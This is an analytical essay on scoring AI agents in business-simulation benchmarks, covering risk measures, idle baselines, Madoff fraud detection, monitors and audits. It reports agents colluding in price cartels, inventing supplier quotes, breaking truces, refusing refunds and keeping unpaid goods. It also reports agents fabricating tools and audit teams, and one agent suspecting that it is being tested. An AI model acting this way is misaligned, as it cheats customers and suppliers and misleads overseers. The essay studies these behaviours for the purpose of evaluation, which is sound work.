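In the best CEO-Bench run, Claude Fable 5's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as it paid for advertising, product development and computing capacity, but it finished with $12.6 million. A 20% drawdown limit on cash would have stopped the run in the first month. When Chen and colleagues told agents to maximize their cash over 50 days instead of 500, none of the models they tried finished with more cash than it started with.

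Pan and colleagues repeatedly copied a Qwen 3.8 Max agent's shop, let three copies of each version continue, and kept the two shops with the highest estimated worth. Choosing every five days led to a final worth of $108,878, while choosing every day led to $93,111, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. They conclude that a day is too short to tell which decisions were good. That is plausible, but they tried each method only once, and the model's ordinary runs have a standard deviation of about $51,000, so the gap could easily be luck.

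A business also makes few independent bets. The leading models in Business Arena bought only seven or eight products per run. Their 30 daily returns mostly reflect those few purchases, so a Sharpe ratio that treats the days as independent will look much more precise than it is. If each product counts as one bet, the per-bet Sharpe ratio from eight bets has a standard error of about 0.35, so the test could detect only a very large edge.

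Growth can also require concentration, which many risk measures penalize. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated startup for a year with $200,000 and eight employees, and earns money by completing jobs for clients. Each completed job builds trust with the client, which can eventually halve the work that client's later jobs require. The best models settled on one or two clients early. Models that spread their work among many clients never got much of this reduction, and their payroll grew faster than their income. A score that penalized dependence on one client would have penalized the winning strategy. Choosing the right client still took some skill, because about a third of the jobs on offer came from clients who cheated.

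The best scripted strategies in Business Arena bought between 26 and 52 products, so concentrating on a few products isn't always best. Buying many may have worked partly because resale is guaranteed at 85% of cost, which makes trying out a product cheap.

### Who made money in Business Arena

Pan and colleagues based Business Arena's 135 products and 965 supplier offers on real Alibaba.com listings. The agent has to choose suppliers, set prices, pay freight and tariffs, answer buyers' questions and get permits before selling in certain markets. Suppliers sometimes exaggerate their quality, and some news about future demand is false.

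The fifteen models lost money in 51% of their 150 runs. Only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 kept their $80,000 stake in every run. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average at $188,488, fell below that amount in one run.

An agent that did nothing would pay the shop's fixed costs of $200 a day and finish with $74,000. Six models did worse than that on average, mainly because of fines. The fine for a sale without the required permit starts at $500 and rises with each further violation, up to five times that amount, or more for large orders. Ten small violations cost $20,000. Adding back the average fines puts the six models between about $66,000 and $80,000, close to the idle agent. The bottom of the ranking therefore mostly shows which models failed to get permits. Getting permits is part of running a business, but failing to get them is weak evidence of how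 well a model can choose products or set prices.

Pan and colleagues also wrote six complete strategies as ordinary programs, using only information that the agents could see. The best one finished with $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. It treats every combination of product and country as an uncertain opportunity, updates its estimates as sales come in, and moves stock and money toward the combinations that are doing well. It turned over its capital 3.1 times, compared with about twice for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other five strategies made between $127,000 and $260,000. These results show that it was possible to make much more money than the models did, but not how much a human merchant would earn, because the people who wrote the strategies could study the kind of market they were writing for.

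### What the ablations prove

A high score could still come from exploiting quirks of the simulator. To check for this, Pan and colleagues ran *ablations*, in which they changed one part of a scripted strategy and kept the rest the same. They compared competent behavior with neglect and with shortcuts that might fool the simulator. These are the average results for four skills, over ten simulated worlds:

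| Skill | Competent | Neglect | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | $144,069 | $65,816 (buys in bulk blindly) | $80,433 (buys only the cheapest) |
| Pricing | $144,069 | $35,697 (prices near cost) | $93,806 (fixed, very high markup) |
| Market events | $115,791 | $91,883 (ignores them) | $109,183 (believes every rumor) |
| Tariffs | $99,899 | about $74,000 (no active choice of route) | $70,267 (ignores tariffs) |

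Competent behavior earned more each time, which is good evidence that the simulator rewards these skills, but the size of the reward varies a lot. Checking whether rumors were true earned only $6,600 more than believing all of them, and good customer service earned $4,000 to $6,000 more than ignoring customers. In the tariff test, an agent that ignored tariffs ended with $74,000, exactly what an idle agent would have.

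Two of the other ablations don't fit the conclusion that more competent strategies always earn more. In a test of supplier relationships, the strategy that ignored them came first with $105,382, slightly ahead of the one that managed them carefully. In the advertising test, small experiments added $21.45 of net worth per dollar spent, and blind spending added $4.94. But the blind strategy spent almost six times as much, so by these figures it added about a third more in total. It looks worse only because Pan and colleagues scored this test per dollar spent, while the leaderboard ranks agents by total worth.

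The ablations also can't rule out shortcuts that nobody thought of. Pan and colleagues chose the shortcuts themselves, and some, such as selling near cost, were unlikely to work. Even so, the fixed high markup earned more than eight of the fifteen models did on average. This comparison is rough because the models played in only one world. A stronger check would be to pay people, or instruct agents, to find ways of making money in the simulator that would fail in a real market.

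### How caution can pass for competence

An idle agent does well on most measures of risk. In Business Arena, it would never go bankrupt, its runs would all end the same way, and its maximum drawdown would be 7.5%. In E-Commerce Bench, daily charges seem to begin only when the agent opens a store, so an idle agent would keep its ¥100,000 and have no drawdown. Fan and colleagues rank models' solvency by drawdown, so this agent would come first. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the most money, ranks ninth of 18. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks fourth with less than a seventh of GPT-5.6 Sol's final assets.

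Qwen 3.7 Max came closest to being idle in Business Arena, using only 22% of its starting capital, the lowest share of any model. A score based on how much money the agent put at risk would have ranked it as the most careful model, even though it lost money in all ten runs. It finished with an average of $47,956. Fines account for about $25,000 of the $32,000 it lost and fixed costs for another $6,000, leaving only about $1,000 for everything else it did.

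Its results weren't steady either, with a standard deviation of about $31,000. That was slightly higher than for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which invested 110% of its starting capital and kept its stake every time. Most of the risk in this shop came from selling without permits, which an agent can do with very little invested.

### Making idleness costly

Fixed costs are the simplest way to penalize idleness. Business Arena's $200 a day adds up to 7.5% of the stake over a run. An idle agent therefore loses money in every run and has a terrible Sharpe ratio, but it stays within a 20% drawdown limit. The payroll in YC-Bench is much harsher. If all eight employees earn the midpoint of their salary ranges, they cost about $47,000 a month, so an idle company would go bankrupt at its fifth payroll.

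High fixed costs also penalize an agent that correctly decides nothing is worth buying. Every real business in *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, so doing nothing would have been the best policy. With high fixed costs, an agent in that position would have to choose between a certain loss and a bad gamble.

Another remedy is to require activity or report it. He et al. tell their agents that they must always have jobs in progress, and *MerchantBench* reports the number of active listings and tool calls alongside profit. Neither approach ensures that an active agent is thinking about its decisions. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn of YC-Bench, accepted 12 jobs from cheating clients and failed all of them, yet it averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt. In Business Arena, Qwen 3.8 Max made 462 calls and averaged $89,423, while Qwen 3.7 Max made about 1,900 and averaged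 little more than half as much.

An evaluator can allow agents to do nothing and subtract an idle agent's result from every score. This passive benchmark costs nothing to run in a simulation, and in Business Arena the idle agent's result is $74,000. A simple scripted business is a more demanding benchmark, but it should follow the same rules as the agents. Chen and colleagues report a script that made $15.8 million, more than any model. However, it chose its advertising channels using the simulator's own table of results, while the agents had to discover that information by experiment. The script was also the best of 24 versions on the same random seed that the models faced, so its profit partly reflects selection.

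Scripted rivals can provide a benchmark inside the market. Business Arena has 60 that follow fixed rules, such as pricing at 95% of the competitors' median, and uses ten of them as baselines to measure whether a seller beat the market. In CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues instead have one fixed language model run the other five firms. Both methods give every agent similar competition. However, an agent that learns a scripted rival's rule could manipulate that rival's prices, which would be harder with people.

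### Survival or profit

CEO-Bench and YC-Bench both end a run when the company's money falls below zero, but they score runs differently. Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, ranked the models by their highest final cash balance, and listed bankruptcies alongside. The last column here gives the possible range of each model's average final cash, counting a bankrupt company as zero.

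| Model | Best run | Bankrupt runs | Possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | $4.2 to $8.4 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | $3.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | $0.8 to $1.6 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | $122,000 to $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 | $25,000 to $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 | $15,000 to $44,000 |

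Ranking by survival would put Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 first because they were the only models that never went bankrupt. But even their best runs lost 63% to 96% of the stake. Ranking by average gives the same top three, in the same order, as ranking by best run, and it also takes GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankruptcies into account.

The best of three runs is still a poor headline result, because a model has three chances to get lucky. GPT-5.6 Sol probably needed skill to reach $11.3 million even once, since the simulator offers no fair bets and most models lost money. But its other two companies failed at around day 190, and anyone deciding whether to use it to run a business would want to know that first.

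He and colleagues rank models by their average over three random seeds and report bankruptcies separately. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and neither went bankrupt. Further down, Kimi K2.5 ranked above Gemini 3 Flash despite going bankrupt in one of its three runs. A reader who cares more about survival could put Gemini 3 Flash above Kimi K2.5.

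*RetailBench* (2026), a simulated supermarket, selects each model's longest-lasting run and uses net worth only to break ties. Two models lasted the full period, and the richer one, GPT-5.5, finished with a net worth of 24,351, compared with 131,510 for a reference strategy. *RetailBench* concludes that lasting the full period doesn't mean running the shop well.

### Should raw profit be the headline?

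The best argument for risk-adjusted scores is that an owner with one shop can't average results over ten. Pan and colleagues similarly say that a useful agent must preserve capital consistently, instead of making up for frequent losses with a few exceptional runs. Their ten runs per model allow a risk-adjusted score that doesn't require valuing stock day by day. The score divides a model's average gain over the idle agent by the standard deviation of its final results. The table shows this score and an estimate of the average log-wealth score based on the same figures.

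| Model | Average final worth | Gain over idle agent, divided by standard deviation | Average log-wealth score (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 1.7 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 2.6 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | 2.3 | 0.37 |

Dividing by the standard deviation moves Gemini 3.1 Pro from first to last of these five and puts GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Few owners would agree with that ranking. Even one standard deviation below its average, GPT-5.6 Sol earns about $122,000, which is more than GPT-5.5's average, and neither model ever lost money. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lower ratio mainly because its gains vary more. The log-wealth score ranks the models in the same order as profit, because heavy losses reduce it sharply but a very good year doesn't.

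For a business test, average profit above a passive benchmark is the better main measure, reported with the number of bankruptcies and the spread of results. Drawdowns and Sharpe ratios within a run depend too much on how the evaluator values inventory, and an agent can fail on them because it invested early. The number of bankruptcies doesn't have these problems if the agent starts with enough cash.

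This preference for raw profit depends on the agent being unable to gamble outside the business. The simulated shops offer no way to gamble, and a bad purchase usually loses money. An agent with $100,000 and an internet connection could open a brokerage account instead of running a shop, and its average profit over a few runs could come from a single lucky trade.

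## What can profit figures not reveal about an agent's conduct?

Sharpe ratios, drawdown limits and repeated runs can expose an agent that gambles, because gambling profits are erratic and hard to repeat. Fraud can bring in a steady profit every month, so a dishonest agent may do better on all of these measures than an honest one.

### Madoff's record

For years, Bernie Madoff told his clients that he was making steady profits from stocks and options. In December 2008 his business turned out to be a giant Ponzi scheme that paid existing investors with money from new ones. In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) studied the monthly returns from December 1990 to October 2008 of Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested its clients' money with Madoff.

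Madoff claimed to use a strategy called split-strike conversion. The investor holds shares of large US companies, buys put options to limit losses, and sells call options. Selling the calls helps pay for the puts but gives up the largest gains. Bernard and Boyle calculated what this strategy would have earned in the same months.

| | Fairfield Sentry, as reported | Split-strike strategy | S&P 500 index |
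|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 10.59% | 11.68% | 9.64% |
| Annual volatility | 2.45% | 10.72% | 14.28% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.47 | 0.66 | about 0.35 |

The fund's Sharpe ratio is more than nine standard errors above zero. Luck can't explain it either, because the best of a million funds without skill would reach a Sharpe ratio of only about 1.15 over a record this long. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* compared the fund with 41 others from July 1989 to February 2001, and the fund would have ranked first on risk-adjusted return.

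A drawdown limit wouldn't have caught Madoff. Sherwood News counts gains in 198 of 215 months for Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested with him, and gives its worst month as a loss of 0.64%. Even if the other 17 months had all been that bad and consecutive, the fund would have fallen by only about 10%. It also beat the S&P 500 on log wealth, since $100 grew to $604 in the fund and $433 in the index. On Goetzmann and colleagues' manipulation-proof measure, the fund was worth about six percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, however much the investor disliked risk. Bernard and Boyle note that this measure was not designed to detect outright fraud.

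Other statistics do look suspicious. The doubt ratio is about 200, well above the 150 at which Brown and colleagues flagged funds. RiskData's *The Madoff Case* (2009) used the *bias ratio*, which compares the number of small gains and small losses, because a manager who falsifies returns tends to report small losses as small gains. Madoff's returns were among the outliers in its screen of 2,281 equity hedge funds.

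The most telling check compared the returns with Madoff's own description of his strategy. Bernard and Boyle calculate that split-strike returns should have a correlation with the market of at least 0.73 in typical conditions. Harry Markopolos, who spent years investigating Madoff, had reported in 2005 that the correlation for Fairfield Sentry was about 0.3. Realistic option prices make Madoff's claim even less believable, because they cut the strategy's return by about five percentage points a year.

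These checks worked because Madoff reported an implausibly high Sharpe ratio and described the strategy he claimed to use. Since he was inventing the numbers, he could have reported lower returns, with ordinary volatility and losses whenever the market fell, and nothing in the record would have revealed the fraud.

An AI agent in a money-earning test usually can't fake its bank balance, because the evaluator can check the account, but the balance doesn't show what the agent owes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers real vending machines in offices, describes a Claude Sonnet 4 agent that sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 with that credit. The customer still had $48,987 left to spend, and none of this debt would have appeared in the agent's bank balance. This agent was foolish, not dishonest, but a swindler who took payment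 for goods and never sent them would also have a balance that left out what it owed.

### Claude Opus 5's vending machine

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record in Vending-Bench 2 with an average final balance of $11,182, earned in runs without rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) wrongly attributes this figure to a competition in which Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints. Andon Labs gives the figure as an average of five runs on its leaderboard, but as an average of six in the caption of a chart it published in September.

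The competition was a separate test, Vending-Bench Arena, where Opus 5 finished second. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games and invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar deals.

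GPT-5.6 Sol also behaved badly. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how it persuaded the other agents to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. As soon as they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent an angry email but said it wouldn't report Sol, because this was competition and not fraud. When Opus 5 then matched that price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

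Refunds are an example of conduct that an evaluator could hardly detect from profits. Over the six games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If Opus 5 received similar complaints, refunding those customers would have cost it about $108 more per game, or 1.5% of its final balance. Its average in the solo test has a ± figure of $2,094, so a $108 difference would be too small to detect.

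Profit figures don't show whether an agent invented a quote to get a lower price. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. The accounts would show the same lower price if Opus 5.5 had bargained honestly.

Andon Labs' September account shows that newer models behave differently from Opus 5, though not always better. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

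| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented quotes, joined price cartels in every arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
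| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

The two most profitable models are only 7% apart in profit, but one never lied and the other lied and kept goods it hadn't paid for. A model can earn the most without lying, as Astra did, but better behavior doesn't always bring higher profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 was more honest than earlier Claude models but made less money. Profit alone would have made this improvement look like a step backward. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 then went back to deceptive bargaining and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

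Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply to the Opus 5 results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* that the company launched the model as its most aligned so far. TechFeed adds that Anthropic claimed the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. These claims and the Opus 5 results could both be true, because a model may rarely deceive across a wide range of tests and still do so often when its instructions reward it. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the agent that its bank balance is the only thing that counts. When Andon Labs tested Claude Mythos Preview in the arena, the prompt also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to the profile *Andon Labs*.

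### Copying a skilled manager

Returns alone may not show how a manager earned them, even when every trade is real. Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* shows that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme because they can mimic a skilled manager's record with a good chance of going undetected.

Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 10% every year for five years. An unskilled mimic can take the hidden risk described earlier by making a fair bet each year that has a 91% chance (1/1.1) of gaining 10% and otherwise loses the whole fund. The mimic has a 62% chance (1/1.1⁵) of winning all five bets. If it does, its returns are identical to the skilled manager's, so a payment rule based only on returns must pay them both the same.

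If the fund starts with $100 million and the manager gets 20% of any profit above the benchmark after five years, the skilled manager makes $61 million for the fund and earns a fee of $12.2 million. The mimic has a 62% chance of earning the same fee, so its expected fee is $7.6 million. Clients bear this cost because fair bets add nothing to the fund on average.

Making the manager wait longer for the fee doesn't solve the problem. With payment after ten years, the mimic's chance of surviving drops to 39%, but a successful fund now pays $31.9 million, so the expected fee rises to $12.3 million. A clawback, which makes managers return earlier fees if the fund later collapses, doesn't solve it either, because the mimic at worst ends up with no fee.

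A penalty for collapse could make mimicry unprofitable. In the five-year example, $20 million is just enough, because a 38% chance of losing it cancels out the expected fee. To be sure of collecting the penalty, the clients would have to make the manager deposit the money at the start. But a skilled manager could have invested that $20 million privately and beaten the benchmark by the same 10% a year, for an extra profit of $12.2 million, which is exactly the fee. A penalty large enough to deter the mimic therefore leaves the skilled manager with no reason to take the job.

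The argument rests on four assumptions: clients see only returns, the mimic can find fair bets at suitable odds, the mimic cares only about expected pay, and the deposit earns no more than the benchmark. A mimic would struggle in a simulated shop that offers no way to gamble, or in a profession where one collapse ends a career. An AI developer entering a leaderboard risks less, because a failed agent just ranks last and the developer can enter another.

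Foster and Young contrast payment schemes with performance measures, some of which can't be manipulated. The log-wealth score, for example, falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, whereas a fee rarely falls below zero. A leaderboard that publishes only the winners has the same weakness as a fee, because it doesn't penalize large losses more than small ones.

Clients who can see the manager's positions are much better off, because they can check for the risk of very rare, large losses. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* identifies this risk as especially useful for disguising luck as skill. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* concludes that contracts must also restrict what managers may trade, because otherwise managers can use trades to cancel out the incentives in their fees. Seeing the positions won't prove that a manager has skill, and it won't help if the manager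 has a hidden account.

### Logs and audits

Evaluators with a full transaction log have more information than Madoff's clients had. Andon Labs could identify the false soda price because it had Opus 5.5's emails, reasoning and earlier purchases, whereas the bank balance alone would have suggested a good deal.

An agent's transcript is hard to review because it is so long. A model produces 60 to 100 million tokens of text in one run of Vending-Bench 2. At 250 words a minute, reading even 60 million tokens would take a person about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

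Andon Labs uses language models to do much of this reading for its real vending machines. Some monitor the agents in real time, but to save money they are given only short, overlapping stretches of messages. Andon Labs acknowledges that these monitors often can't tell whether a statement is true. In the soda example, the purchase and the lie were 13 steps apart, so a monitor that saw ten steps at a time would not have seen both together. Another model later reads the history in much longer pieces, which should catch more of these lies, but only after the agent has acted on them.

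Evaluators also need records that don't come from the agent. When Andon Labs asked a GPT-5 agent how it ordered from Amazon, the agent described a tool that didn't exist. When pressed for details, it gave the tool's name and a list of inputs. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b claimed that a pricing team reviewed its prices and that somebody regularly audited the process. It then made up names for the whole team, including a compliance officer. An evaluator who believed this would have rated the agent's controls as excellent. In these office deployments, the agents mostly invented things to please people, not to make money, so evaluators looking for fraud may overlook such lies.

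Even an accurate log of a simulation may not show how an agent would treat real people. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. If a model thinks its customers are imaginary, refusing them refunds is weak evidence that it would refuse real customers, and behaving well because it thinks an examiner is watching is no better evidence that it would treat them well.

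Auditors can check the log against outside records, for example by asking suppliers what they charged or customers whether their orders arrived. Madoff's case shows why the outside records need to be independent. Fairfield Sentry kept its accounts at Madoff's own brokerage, so Madoff both reported the trades and controlled the records of them.

Overseers can also miss a breach that someone has pointed out to them. One warning about Bernard Madoff, now among the exhibits published by the SEC, the US securities regulator, came from someone whose firm had sold a similar product. That product had lost money in bad months, as it should have, and the writer thought Madoff's claim of only three losing months in 87 was impossible. In November 2005, Harry Markopolos sent the SEC a report titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud*, but Madoff's scheme lasted another three years.

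Even a careful auditor will miss some misconduct when checking only a sample. Suppose an agent lies in 10 of its 400 emails to suppliers, and the auditor checks 20 emails at random. The sample has about a 40% chance of containing at least one lie. If the auditor recognizes only half of the lies in the sample, the chance of catching the agent falls to about 22%. Choosing emails that mention competitors' prices would probably work better than choosing at random, at least until agents learned to phrase their lies differently.

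### Fines and disqualification

Fines inside a simulation lower the profit figure when an agent misbehaves, so they can deter an agent that only tries to maximize its balance. In one arena run, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund requests partly because it saw no clear penalty. It was right, as TechRepublic reports that management never took action and that every message to management received the same automatic reply, saying the report "may or may not be acted upon".

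A fine deters this kind of agent only if its size times the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. By the estimate above, ignoring refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a game. If the simulator detected this in one game out of ten, the fine would have to be more than $1,080. A $500 fine would cost the agent an average of $50 a game, less than half of what it saved by ignoring refunds.

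A test can impose rising fines on repeat offenders, as Business Arena does for missing permits. But software can fine an agent only for breaches that the designers anticipated and the software can detect. It can easily check for a missing permit, but someone would have to compare an email with past invoices to catch a false claim about a competitor's price. Large fines also punish honest mistakes as heavily as deliberate misconduct, unless the rules distinguish between them.

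A dishonest agent can still rank first after being fined. If it earns $12,000 and pays $1,000 in fines, its net profit of $11,000 beats an honest agent's $10,500. Evaluators would have to report the fines and breaches separately from profit for readers to notice the misconduct.

Disqualification prevents an agent from offsetting a breach with profit, but the evaluator has to decide how serious a breach must be to disqualify it. A rule against any lie would leave only GPT-6 Astra of the five models in the table above. A rule against price cartels alone would remove Opus 5 but let GPT-6 Sol keep second place, even though it obtained goods it never paid for.

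How the evaluator scores disqualified runs also affects whether an agent gains by cheating. Suppose an agent averages $10,000 when honest and $10,500 when it cheats, and the evaluator catches it cheating in one run out of ten. If the evaluator drops that run and averages the others, the cheating agent scores $10,500. If the evaluator counts that run as zero, the agent scores $9,450, which is less than its honest average.

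Rivals can help detect breaches, but they have their own reasons for complaining. GPT-5.6 Sol demanded that Opus 5 be disqualified for matching a price cut that Sol had made first. If management had believed every complaint, the agent that made the most accusations could have won. An evaluator has to check the logs before acting on a report, so the volume of logs is still a problem.

Clear instructions may be an easy way to prevent some of these breaches. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which telling models not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. If an agent lies despite knowing the rules, it also can't plausibly have mistaken lying for normal bargaining. However, a test that forbids specific misconduct doesn't show whether the agent would have avoided it on its own.

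### Waiting for claims to arrive

An evaluator can delay scoring an agent until customers have had time to ask for refunds, suppliers have sent their bills and any legal claims are resolved. This would catch an agent that collects payments in the final week and never ships the goods. It would also catch the store credit from Andon Labs' office deployment, if the evaluator subtracts unused credit from the balance.

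Waiting before ranking agents by profit matters more when the customers are real. *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranked its models after 77 hours, but people who pay by card usually have months to dispute a charge. In that test at Andon Labs, the Claude businesses included a translation service and a shop for funeral programs, where a customer might discover a mistake only after using the product. There were so few sales that refunds could hardly have changed the results much, but they could decide the ranking in a test where agents earn much more money.

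In a simulation, the evaluator can continue the run after the agent stops trading and deduct any later claims. With a real business, a lawsuit may still be unresolved when people have lost interest in the model. The evaluator can set aside money for open claims, but then the final score depends partly on a guess about who will win in court.

Delayed scoring also relies on people knowing that an agent has wronged them. A supplier that matched an invented quote won't bill for the difference, and customers who paid a cartel's price of $2.15 don't know that the drink might have been cheaper. Even if they knew, many wouldn't spend an hour seeking a refund for a soda. Madoff's clients had no reason to complain while their statements showed gains, so delaying the score by ten years wouldn't have helped them. Bernard and Boyle thought the scheme would probably still have been running in 2009 if the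 financial crisis hadn't happened.
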